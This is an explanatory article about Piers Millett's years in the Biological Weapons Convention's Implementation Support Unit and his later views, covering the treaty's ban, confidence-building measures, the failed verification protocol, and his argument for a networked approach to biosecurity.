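# Piers Millett and the Biological Weapons Convention: the secretariat years and later views on the treaty

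## What is the Biological Weapons Convention, and what did Piers Millett do in its secretariat?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Governments began signing it in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small Geneva office in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), serves the treaty's members, known as states parties. Piers Millett began working in the treaty's secretariat in 2001, before the ISU existed. He later became the unit's deputy head and was its acting head when he left in 2014.

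### What the treaty bans and what it leaves out

In Article I, the core of the treaty, each state party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The ban depends on purpose, a test lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, and has no list of forbidden microbes. A vaccine manufacturer may lawfully grow the anthrax bacterium, but not in amounts that no peaceful programme could need. The criterion covers even organisms nobody has yet made, but anyone who wants to judge a laboratory must know what the people in it intend, and research on defence can look very much like research on attack.

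Article I does not itself forbid using the weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already done so. States parties agreed in 1996 that any use would also breach the BWC. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2023) therefore lists use among the prohibited acts.

Article III forbids states parties to pass such weapons to anyone or help anyone acquire them. Article IV obliges each state party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Article X protects their right to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. In *Improving Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of papers from the treaty's meetings, Millett (2011) pointed out that Article IV came with no guidance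 on what the national measures should include, how they should work in practice or where a government might find help with them.

In the same book, Masood Khan, the Pakistani diplomat who presided over the treaty's 2006 conference, called the treaty "an instrument of principle rather than procedure". He noted that it has no monitoring or verification, no organisation to carry it out, no details of how to investigate an alleged breach, and no organised help for members. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has filed such a complaint, in 2022, over debunked claims about biological weapons in Ukraine. Diplomats spent years negotiating a protocol to add verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

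The BWC has 189 states parties, according to UNODA. The two newest, the Comoros and Kiribati, joined in February and May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), a project that reports on the Geneva meetings. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Critics often call the BWC weak because it has no institutional structure and no formal verification. In August 2026, CBW Events (2026) accepted both points but observed that biological weapons had not become widespread in the way many commentators had feared. It is hard to establish how much of that is due to the treaty, and the Soviet Union ran a large offensive programme for years after joining.

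### The office in Geneva

Millett set out the history of the treaty's staff in a chapter for Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues' *Preventing Biological Threats* (2015), a textbook on biological security. At first the UN lent officials for meetings. In the 1990s the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, who chaired the protocol negotiations, asked for and got a dedicated assistant, and later a second, part-time one. After the negotiations failed, states parties paid for a temporary secretariat of three and a half posts to run a modest programme of yearly meetings. The Sixth Review Conference, one of a series that states parties hold about every five years, created the ISU in December 2006. Khan explained that the decision rested on "the positive and practical contribution the temporary secretariat has made". The treaty has no provision for institutional support, so UN Geneva (2007) described the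 decision as a landmark when the unit opened in August 2007.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit had a narrow mandate. Its first annual report, *REPORT OF THE IMPLEMENTATION SUPPORT UNIT* (2007), summarised the mandate as support for the treaty's administration and implementation, promotion of universal membership, and the exchange of confidence-building measures, the yearly forms in which states report on relevant activities. In UN Geneva's *NEW UNIT CREATED TO COMBAT BIOLOGICAL WEAPONS* (2007), Sergio Duarte, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, stressed communication among governments. Contacts with scientific institutions and non-governmental organisations would follow "upon request".

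Three people did this work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2009) named them as Richard Lennane, the head; Millett, whose official title was Political Affairs Officer; and Ngoc Phuong Huynh, Associate Political Affairs Officer. The same three were in post in 2011, when the unit was close to its expiry date. Under a sunset clause in its mandate, it would cease to exist at the next Review Conference unless states parties acted, and South Africa's *Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit* (2011), a paper written for that conference, noted that they had funded it only for 2007 to 2011. The states parties renewed the mandate in December 2011 and also gave the unit the job of running a database of requests for and offers of assistance.

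The unit works for all the treaty's members, but by Millett's account for Whitby and colleagues, each country remains responsible for carrying out the treaty, and the unit does not give the "substantive assistance" that international organisations offer under the nuclear and chemical regimes. Its staff can prepare documents, advise the diplomat who chairs a meeting, answer enquiries, remind governments of deadlines, collect their reports, perform "basic analysis" and circulate the results on a restricted website. The mandate, as Millett describes it, does not let them inspect a laboratory, investigate an accusation or rule on whether a state is complying with the treaty. Millett also wrote that the unit "helps shape the content and outcome" of the treaty's processes. This is plausible, because officials who brief each year's chair and remember what members agreed five years earlier have influence,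 although they would lose it if any member suspected them of taking sides.

The office has grown a little. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five staff, led by Daniel Feakes, and an intern. It gives no budget for the unit but refers to a separate report on the treaty's finances. The core money comes from states parties, which in 2011 paid for the unit through the budget of their annual meetings. UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes how the unit has sought extra funds for further work, such as helping African governments to implement the treaty. At one point unpaid contributions, though small for a treaty of this reach, threatened to close the unit, which then still had three people and was the treaty's only permanent staff. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* put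 the treaty's deficit at $379,557, later reduced to $188,631.

### Millett's posts, 2001 to 2014

Millett took a degree in microbiology at Leeds and then studied international politics at Bradford, according to EBRC's *Piers Millet*, a biography on the site of a research consortium for engineering biology. His Bradford doctorate covered the past, present and future of biological warfare against animals, particularly the implications of advances in the life sciences for such weapons. The combination was useful in an office where the other staff were trained in diplomacy and international relations. Lennane was a former Australian diplomat who had taken part in the protocol negotiations, and Huynh had a master's degree in international relations.

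According to the author's note in Millett's 2011 edited volume, Millett had served in the secretariat of every BWC meeting since 2001. As deputy head, Millett was also Deputy Secretary of the meetings, dealt with international and expert bodies, and worked on implementation, membership and confidence-building. The book came out of this work. It took five years and extra resources from Norway, and Millett thanked Lennane and Huynh for shouldering the three-person unit's work in the meantime.

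Lennane was still head of the unit in December 2013, when the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2013) listed him as its secretary. He left on 1 March 2014, according to the official notices collected in UNODA's *News from 2014* (2014). In April the year's chair, the Swiss ambassador Urs Schmid, told states parties that UNODA would send one of its branch chiefs, Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, to run the unit until it had recruited a permanent head. He asked them to approve the funding under a silence procedure, meaning that it would pass unless someone objected by 2 May. Kraatz-Wadsack took over on 15 May, and the note announcing this described Millett as "Acting Head" and gave 28 June as his departure date. None of the notices gives the date he became acting head, but he most likely held the post from 1 March to 15 May, about eleven weeks. The Wilson Center's later biography, *Piers Millett*, uses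 the title without dates.

### Reviewing the science

Because Article I defines what is banned by its purpose, states parties must keep checking whether new biology still falls within its scope. Review Conferences have therefore considered developments in science and technology when reviewing that article, but without setting aside specific time for them. Until 2006, the conferences relied on material from governments, few of which sent any. For the 2006 conference, the secretariat combined contributions from governments and international bodies into a single synthesis for the first time.

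After 2007 the unit began to write its own papers. The most substantial was for the Seventh Review Conference in 2011. The staff prepared it before governments had sent in their reviews. Millett explained in Whitby and colleagues that it therefore complemented those reviews, whereas earlier papers had relied on them. One part covered developments that could help someone make or improve a weapon or get round existing controls. Another covered developments that could help against disease, such as better detection, diagnosis and treatment. A third covered enabling technologies, the general tools for reading, altering and engineering living systems. A longer version went online. The unit issued its papers under its own name, and Millett was not necessarily their sole author. But he was the microbiologist of the three staff, and iGEM's *Security* (2010), a web page for a student competition discussed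 below, assigns the technical side of the unit's work to him.

States parties reviewed science every year from 2012, and Millett counted their contributions in the first three years. Thirteen of the treaty's roughly 170 members had given talks or submitted papers. Two states each presented three papers or talks, two presented two each, and nine others made a presentation or submitted a paper. The unit produced five background papers in the same period, including one on experiments that had made bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Millett concluded that there was "limited willingness or capacity" to take part in such reviews, though he conceded that his count left out impromptu remarks and smaller contributions. Governments that lack experts need help to take part, but another background paper will not persuade those that lack interest.

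The chapter ends by comparing who might do the job. If only governments contribute, few will. Outside scientists would bring in far more material, but would find it harder to say what it means for the treaty. A body that works with both scientists and diplomats, such as the ISU, needs money and the trust of both groups. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had suggested that scientific bodies identify developments, national experts weigh them and the annual meeting of states parties decide on action. Millett reported that members broadly accepted these steps but disagreed over who should take them. Millett, who had spent years doing this work, judged that the ISU "has demonstrated that it can do the job". The chapter offers no outside assessment of whether the papers changed what governments decided.

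### Outreach to biologists

Between 2007 and 2010 the unit took part in 135 events in 45 countries. Its closest ties were with synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems. The contact began at a scientific workshop in 2006 and led to an invitation to address the field's world congress in Hong Kong in 2008, and to further appearances at Stanford in 2011 and London in 2013. The staff also brought synthetic biologists to Geneva to brief diplomats, and helped chairs find scientists who could speak at the formal meetings as guests. The deputy head sat on a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that studied the growing overlap between chemistry and biology.

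The unit's most sustained effort was its work from 2009 to 2014 with iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams build biological systems. One member of the unit served as a judge, was the competition's first coordinator for security, and became a founding member of its safety committee. The Wilson Center biography identifies Millett as a founding member of that committee. According to the iGEM page, students in 2010 were to show in their project description that they had thought about how others could misuse their work, to help write a code against hostile use, and to find out what laws applied in their own country. One proposed element of the code was a recognition that a student's own good intentions are not enough.

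The page presents all this as a way to let science proceed, and argues that neither biologists nor outsiders could secure biology alone. It asks fairly little of a team, and its tone was voluntary. Still, it reached people at the start of their careers who would otherwise have had little contact with a disarmament treaty. The figures in Millett's chapter measure activity, such as events attended and talks given, so they don't show whether any team changed or dropped a project as a result.

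### The 2013 articles on dual-use research

The bird flu experiments are the best-known case of "dual use research of concern", peaceful research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Influenza researchers had suspended the work for a year and resumed it in January 2013. That spring, Millett wrote about the experiments for biologists in general in *Biology Gone Bad*, an article for the Society of Biology's magazine. He reminded readers that state weapons programmes had exploited every peaceful advance available to them, and warned that the flu dispute was only a beginning.

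In a companion post for the society's blog, Millett wrote that there was "no sure fire way" to get the most from biology while keeping its risks down. The researchers had used their pause partly to explain the public health benefits of the work, but much of the press remained unconvinced. The World Health Organization had called a meeting, the US National Institutes of Health had issued draft rules, and a group that included a Nobel laureate had asked for an ethical review. With rules coming, Millett urged biologists to tell policymakers what those rules should contain. He wrote that they needed to persuade colleagues that the wider consequences of research deserved attention, show the public that they were responsible stewards, and convince governments that biologists "must be involved in all efforts to oversee biology".

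In the post, Millett asked readers whether the flu experiments should have gone ahead but did not give his own answer, as one would expect from an official who answered to every state party. He added at the end that the views were personal and not necessarily those of the UN or the BWC. The biologists who know most about an experiment are often the ones who want to perform it, and a call for their involvement leaves open how much weight their judgement should carry when others think the work too dangerous.

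## What did the Review Conferences and the confidence-building measures achieve in those years?

Millett's 2013 articles expressed his own views, but his office worked mainly on the meetings at which states parties run the treaty. Its staff also drafted speeches for the chairman, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's report for 2009.

### How a Review Conference works

Article XII of the treaty called for one conference, within five years of entry into force, to examine how the treaty was working and what new science meant for it. States parties held that conference in March 1980 and decided to hold another about five years later. They have kept roughly to that interval since. Before each conference, a preparatory committee meets and asks the secretariat for background papers. At the conference, delegates go through the treaty article by article and record how they understand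 each one and what members should do about it. They adopt the result, the Final Declaration, by consensus.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that delegations rarely get all they want, but a text can pass by consensus if each of them thinks its gains outweigh its losses. One determined objector can still block agreement. The Fifth Review Conference, which delegates suspended in 2001 and resumed a year later, never adopted a Final Declaration. The smaller yearly meetings can also be blocked. In December 2025, states parties opened and closed theirs on a single day after Russia raised procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

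In a 2009 chapter for the *Biological Weapons Reader* of the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil-society group that follows the treaty, Millett sorted states parties' commitments by how firmly they bind. The treaty is law and contains what states "must" do. Final Declarations contain what they "should" do. Governments have actively agreed to these declarations, but no parliament or president has endorsed them, so they are politically but not legally binding. The reports of the yearly meetings contain what states "could" do.

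States parties have used their declarations to settle questions that the treaty's drafters left open, without reopening the text. In 1986 they agreed that the treaty covers all future scientific developments and applies to non-state actors, which brought bioterrorism within its scope. In 1991 they confirmed that it covers agents directed at animals and plants as well as people. The weak point of Millett's scheme is the word "should", because governments disagree about how much a politically binding promise obliges them to do, and this disagreement has mattered most for the confidence-building measures.

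### The Sixth and Seventh conferences

The Sixth Review Conference met from 20 November to 8 December 2006. Millett called it the most substantive review since 1991, and his chapter lists many results. States parties agreed that they need export controls, criminal laws that also apply outside their territory, and basic standards of safety and security for dangerous material in legitimate use. They set out requirements for educating scientists about misuse. They also closed a loophole over the deadline for states that had signed but not yet ratified the treaty to destroy any weapons.

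The practical decisions probably made more difference. Besides creating the ISU, the conference asked each government to name a national contact point, adopted a plan to recruit new members, and ordered four more years of meetings. Millett reported that eight states joined in the two years after the plan, though nobody can say how many would have joined without the plan.

The Seventh Review Conference, from 5 to 22 December 2011, was more modest. States parties kept the ISU, set up another programme of meetings for 2012 to 2015, and revised the forms for the confidence-building measures. They also encouraged one another to report "at least biannually" on peaceful cooperation under Article X. In English, "biannually" can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events reported that delegates in Geneva were still trying to settle the meaning in August 2026, when they found that the versions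 in the other five official languages all referred to every other year. The ambiguity had lasted nearly fifteen years, which suggests that few governments consult a Final Declaration when they decide what to report.

### The yearly meetings and their "common understandings"

Between Review Conferences, states parties held two meetings a year on topics chosen in advance. A Meeting of Experts gathered information in the summer, and a Meeting of States Parties decided in December what that information meant for the treaty. From 2004, the summer meeting's report listed the proposals and points that participants had made, the chair condensed the list into a synthesis paper, and diplomats worked from that paper in December. The topics included national laws and the security of pathogens (2003), disease surveillance and responses to alleged attacks (2004), codes of conduct for scientists (2005),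 national and regional implementation (2007), laboratory safety and the oversight of science (2008), building capacity against disease (2009) and assistance after an alleged attack (2010).

The chairs gradually opened the meetings to outsiders. In 2005 the British chairman, John Freeman, invited scientific academies and professional bodies as "guests of the meeting", the first experts from outside governments and international organisations to take part. The 2007 meetings had a session for industry. In 2008 guests could question delegates as well as address them, and experts presented their work on posters.

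Attendance rose well above that of the previous decade. About 30 states had regularly taken part in the protocol negotiations of the 1990s, while about 100 came to the meetings of 2007 to 2010. The expert meeting of August 2008 drew 96 states and nearly 500 delegates. The comparison somewhat favours the later meetings, because the protocol negotiators had to attend 24 sessions in seven years to argue over a legally binding text, whereas a week of exchanging experience took little effort and committed nobody to anything. Not everyone who attended contributed, as Millett's count of talks and papers on science from 2012 showed.

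The meetings produced "common understandings", which Millett defined as shared national positions on steps that might help a state meet its obligations. At the 2005 meetings on codes of conduct, for example, states parties agreed that a code should fit with national law, be clear to scientists and the wider public, avoid impeding discovery, and be reviewed regularly. The Sixth Review Conference endorsed this and the other common understandings reached since 2003, which raised them from things states could do to things they should do. In 2008 states parties discussed codes again and recognised that further strategies were needed to get scientists to adopt them.

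Millett judged the first round of meetings a "much greater success than predicted", and quoted India's statement that initial scepticism about them had proved wrong. This is a fair judgement of the diplomacy after the breakdown of 2001, since governments that could not agree on a protocol still agreed on much else, and the meetings prepared many of the decisions of 2006. But the chapter mostly traces agreements from one document to the next. It covers much less of what any government then did differently at home, although outsiders could look for such changes in the ISU's database of national laws, which the chapter describes.

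### The confidence-building forms

Feakes, in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023), calls the confidence-building measures (CBMs) the treaty's "only formal tool" for promoting transparency. The Second Review Conference created four in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve peaceful cooperation. Experts from 39 states met the following spring to draw up the forms, and 17 states sent in the first returns that year. The Third Review Conference expanded the system in 1991, and it has since changed only slightly, in 2011. The contents below follow the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

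| Form | What a state reports | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover sheet, with boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare" | 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in work directly related to the treaty | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence research and development programmes | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, or similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
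| C | Efforts to publish relevant research and promote its peaceful use | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive or defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Facilities that produce vaccines for people | 1991 |

Every state party should file a return each year, even if only to tick "nothing to declare". All other states parties may read it, but the public may do so only if the government that filed it agrees.

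Before 2007 the returns were handled very poorly. UN staff bound them, untranslated, into a single volume that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages, and sent printed copies to diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva. They had no explicit authority to remind a government that its return was late. The Sixth Review Conference could not agree on any change to the forms, but it fixed the procedure by giving the job to the new ISU, which could send reminders and arrange help for governments that wanted it.

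### One return, from January to the archive

A hypothetical country has one high-containment laboratory, a factory that makes vaccines for people, another that makes vaccines for cattle, and no biodefence programme. By mid-January the ISU reminds its national contact point, an official in the health ministry, that the return for the previous calendar year is due on 15 April. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) gives advice on filling it in.

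The official asks the laboratory about its work (form A), the disease-control agency about any unusual outbreaks (B), the research council about publications (C), the justice ministry about new laws (E) and the human-vaccine factory about its production (G). The official leaves out the cattle-vaccine factory because form G covers only human vaccines, and ticks "nothing to declare" for past weapons programmes. Some of these bodies may be slow to answer, since in many countries the contact point has no legal power to demand the information. The official can still file after April, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises that a late return is much better than none.

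The official sends the return by email or through the online platform and marks it restricted, so that only other states parties can open it. ISU staff post it on the platform and add the country to the year's count. They can answer questions about completing a form, but they have no mandate to analyse the contents, so nobody in Geneva compares the return with last year's or asks whether the laboratory left anything out.

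Suppose an official in a neighbouring country does read it and notices that the laboratory has doubled its staff. There is no routine way to ask about this. The neighbour can ask privately or request formal consultations under Article V of the treaty, but a formal request could look like an accusation.

### How many states take part

The figures below are the number of returns for each year. Those up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the 2023 figure from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), and the 2024 and 2025 figures from a briefing by Daniel Feakes, the unit's chief, transcribed by the United Nations (2025).

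| Period | Returns, year by year |
|---|---|
| 2001–2006, before the ISU | 41, 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011, the ISU's first term | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2014, to Millett's departure | 69, 65, 72 |
| 2015–2021 | 73, 83, 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, to mid-August | 102 |

The number of confidence-building returns rose by three-quarters between 2001 and 2014, but much of the increase came before the ISU existed. It rose again in 2007, the first year of reminders and electronic filing, then hardly changed until after Millett left. Because membership was also growing, the share of states taking part stayed at around 40 per cent, as Millett noted in 2009. He called this "something of a resurgence" after the decline of the late 1990s, which was accurate but generous.

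Millett also counted 105 states that had filed at least once, 47 that had filed every year since the Sixth Review Conference, and nine that had never missed a year since 1987. The unit's table for 2021 also shows nine states with a complete record: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. That number could not have grown, because a state that has missed a year can never regain a complete record. The 63 states that filed in each of the six years to 2025 are a more useful sign of regular filing.

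Participation passed half of the membership for the first time in 2021 and reached about three-fifths in 2024. Feakes attributed the rise largely to outreach funded by voluntary contributions, along with greater interest among governments. Since 2022 his staff had run 55 training events for participants from 145 states parties, and the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. He warned that the gains could reverse if the donations stopped. Japan has also promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a country might send only its summary of laws in its first year of filing and add other forms later (BWPP, 2023).

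### What the people who use the returns think of them

In *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied what the system achieves. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts, including Millett and members of the ISU. The researchers coded the interviews by theme and did not attribute views to individuals, so readers cannot tell what Millett said. They had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and those who accepted came from 24. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with countries that file returns regularly, so the study is better evidence on what is wrong with the returns than on why other governments send none.

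The interviewees disagreed over whether "politically binding" means that states are obliged to file returns or only encouraged to. They agreed more readily that the first return is the hardest, because afterwards officials know whom to ask and can update the previous year's text. The filing record supports this, since 88 of the 128 states that had filed a first return by 2020 filed in at least half of the years that followed.

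Many interviewees doubted that returns were accurate or complete. They thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything not already available elsewhere. Honest officials also make mistakes, and countries differ over what counts as biodefence. Some interviewees argued that the forms were outdated. Form A covers laboratories at the highest level of containment, while much work with dangerous pathogens takes place at lower levels. Russia has proposed a form on military biological work abroad, which several interviewees rejected as politically motivated. It has also proposed adding animal-vaccine plants to form G. Some interviewees found this idea useful, while others thought it would reveal little about compliance.

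Analysis of the returns was weaker still. Even wealthy governments read them selectively, often looking only at those from neighbours, countries with similar programmes or countries they already suspected. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating the returns would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but governments had made public only 31 of the 104 returns that the team counted for 2023. Several interviewees suspected that some states had restricted their returns years ago and never thought about it again.

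Shearer and colleagues concluded that the measures "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. The ISU's own polling is, if anything, more damaging, because returns can reassure other countries only if someone there reads them. At a workshop in late 2024, ISU staff questioned about 60 national contact points, the people most likely to take an interest. Only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' returns, 34 per cent did so sometimes, and 59 per cent hardly ever or never did. A good filing record does not prove much either, since the Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, when its secret weapons programme was still running.

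Defenders of the system reply that much of the benefit goes to the state that files. Delegations told the Johns Hopkins team that collecting the information had taught them which laboratories and agencies they had, and where their laws had gaps. CBW Events adds that the exercise brings together ministries that would not otherwise discuss the treaty. Kenya may be an example. According to the notes on contributors in Millett's 2011 collection, it set up a national committee in 2009 whose duties included preparing the returns and drafting a biosecurity law. Kenya filed its first return in 2010, though it later missed three years. Past returns also provide a baseline. The online platform holds more than 2,300, going back to 1987, and a government worried about a particular laboratory could look up what its owner had declared over several decades.

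This is a good defence of filling in the forms, but it changes their purpose. The states parties of 1986 wanted to reduce suspicion between governments, and better housekeeping within each government does that only indirectly. The baseline is also less reliable than it looks if officials start from last year's text and no one checks it. Feakes himself told states parties that the measures were never designed as tools for assessing compliance, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to catch cheats. But they could do more to clear up honest doubts if someone read the returns and asked questions. In the 2024 poll, 77 per cent of the contact points saw value in discussing returns collectively. The United Nations meeting of August 2025 considered a proposal that the ISU should compile factual information from the returns. Switzerland wanted the unit to report on their substance as well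 as their number. Iran asked where the information would come from and objected to the use of open sources.

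## Why does the treaty have no verification, and what did Millett argue could work without it?

States parties rely on unchecked forms because they have never agreed on anything stronger. They came closest in the 1990s, and Millett joined the secretariat in the year the attempt failed.

### From first suspicions to the collapse of 2001

Article II of the treaty gave states nine months to destroy any biological weapons they held or convert them to peaceful use, but nobody had the job of checking. In The Trench's *Aiming for a future verification system for the BTWC*, the text of a talk from November 2024, the arms-control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders observed that the treaty's drafters therefore never had to work out what verification would be for. (BTWC is the same treaty, with a T for "toxin".)

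In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States raised its suspicions about the outbreak with Moscow during the treaty's first Review Conference, in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible.

At the Third Review Conference in 1991, states parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and looked at 21 measures, from surveillance of scientific publications to on-site interviews. It found that no single measure would be enough but that some measures in combination could strengthen the treaty, as Revill recounts in *Verifying the BWC* (2023), a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

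A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995. The negotiators envisaged an organisation of about 250 people that would make about 100 visits and inspections a year and cost $30 million annually.

In July 2001 the negotiators were considering a compromise text by their chairman, Tóth. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported it as the basis for a political decision. On 25 July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and companies' secrets, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Some American experts disagreed. Two weeks earlier the former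 disarmament ambassador James Leonard had told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the country safer, according to the published version of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

The American decision ended the talks, but they might have failed anyway. Supporting a text as a basis for decision does not mean agreeing to every clause, and Zanders recalled that the negotiators' running draft was still full of brackets, which mark disputed passages.

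The dispute continued at the Fifth Review Conference that November. On the opening day John Bolton, a US under secretary of state, accused Iraq and North Korea of breaching the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Countries Thought to Be Violating BWC*. At the last moment the United States proposed abolishing the Ad Hoc Group. Other delegations refused, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year to save it from outright failure, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organisation. When delegates returned in November 2002 for a planned two-week session, they finished in four days. They agreed to meet yearly, but the Arms Control Association complained that the agenda left out the most urgent subjects, including non-compliance and transparency. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, although its mandate formally remains open.

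### Why amounts mean little in biology

Part of the American objection was technical, and that part has merit. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its general ban with lists of chemicals and threshold quantities that inspectors can use. If a factory declares forty tonnes of a listed chemical, inspectors can compare that figure with its tanks and sales records and ask about a missing tonne.

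Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a similar declaration would soon be out of date. Revill (2024) recalls in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that negotiators in the protocol talks noted that a laboratory within a permitted amount could exceed it "within a matter of hours". Lists also take years to negotiate and miss new agents. Margaret Kosal, a former science adviser at the US Department of Defense, added in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), a written debate among specialists, that lists would show a cheat what to avoid.

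Checking equipment helps little more, because vaccine makers, hospitals and universities use the same kinds. There is also a lot of it to watch. Revill counted about 17,000 institutions that published papers on biology in 2022. Watching only the 51 laboratories with the highest level of containment would be more manageable, but about half of them are smaller than a tennis court, and a weapons programme would not have to use a laboratory of that kind.

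Amy Smithson, a US researcher on weapons proliferation, argued in the same debate that governments had given up too easily. She had asked senior scientists from the American pharmaceutical industry whether skilled inspectors could tell if a commercial site was doing something other than its stated business. The scientists considered 14 aspects of a site, such as its supplies, waste and animal facilities. They expected inspections to be highly or very highly effective for seven and ineffective for only one. They were not worried about trade secrets, because US drug regulators already arrive unannounced and look wherever they like. They gave the draft protocol a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors and too little time.

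That grade supports Washington's claim that the protocol would have caught few cheats, but it undermines the broader claim that no inspection could catch them. The grade was also a forecast, and it covered declared commercial plants, not hidden laboratories. There was little practical evidence, and it conflicted. US trial inspections in 1995 and 1996 found that companies would lose confidential information. British trials found that "managed access", which lets a host shield sensitive items while answering inspectors' questions, could prevent this. Smithson's group had designed further trials, but by 2011 the US government had not run them.

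### Millett's networked approach

Millett questioned whether an inspectorate was the right model for biology. He made this argument in a chapter of his 2011 collection, whose contributors gave their own views, not the UN's.

In the traditional model, as Millett described it, governments recognise a threat from a particular weapon, negotiate a treaty and fund an international organisation to do the daily work of inspections and technical guidance. Each member also regulates its own industry and scientists. Authority runs from the top down, the rules are hard to change because they bind everyone, and money and expertise collect in one place. Inspectors judge compliance mainly by finding out who has which technology, where, and what they use it for. Millett granted that this model has global reach and uses the power of states well. But it focuses less on people's behaviour, and because foreign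 and defence ministries run it, health officials and biologists find it hard to take part.

The BWC had no inspectorate, so it had become what Millett called an "evolved network". Under the treaty, governments, international agencies, companies and scientific bodies could meet on the one subject they shared. Each kept its own expertise, with public health agencies handling disease in people and veterinary agencies disease in animals, which reduced duplication. The arrangements could change quickly. The methods were aimed at people: criminal laws against those who would misuse biology, education for those who might do harm through ignorance, and codes of conduct and good practice for everyone else. The network also depended on its members knowing one another, which the "speed-networking" sessions at the Geneva meetings supported.

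Millett acknowledged that no model is perfect, that the BWC was still a long way from a comprehensive answer to biological weapons, and that its approach was not wholly separate from the traditional one. States did not agree that a technical solution was possible, but if someone found one, they could add it to the network.

### Where the argument is weak

The methods Millett listed work best on people who do not want to make weapons, or whose government will stop them if they try. A code of conduct may restrain a careless student, and a good law helps police arrest a terrorist. But a government that has decided to build biological weapons writes its own laws and can order its scientists to keep quiet. The chapter does not explain how a network would discover such a programme or deter a government from starting one.

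Networks can help after an attack. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons draws on a roster of scientists and laboratories in many countries instead of a standing inspectorate. However, the mechanism is not part of the BWC and does not investigate secret development.

The better evidence for Millett's view comes from countries that want to comply. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenya, with help from South Africa, Switzerland and the ISU, brought in scientists and managers from 37 institutions to prepare its confidence-building return. Botswana followed the Kenyan and South African example, filed its first return in 2022 and now advises its neighbours. Some of these writers took part in the work they praise, but these are the kind of results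 Millett had in mind, and it is not obvious that an inspectorate would have achieved them faster.

Millett wrote that the BWC had looked for other methods "mainly out of necessity", and that the resulting network had grown without a plan. Much of that necessity came from Washington. Bolton had said that traditional arms-control measures were "not workable for biological weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference* (2002). Millett shared some of this doubt but wanted more international work, while Bolton wanted as short a conference as possible. The network may still be a good arrangement even though it arose by accident, but some of its supposed virtues look like attempts to make the best of the situation. For example, Millett cited the ISU's expiry date as a sign of flexibility, but it must have made the three people who worked there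 feel insecure about their jobs.

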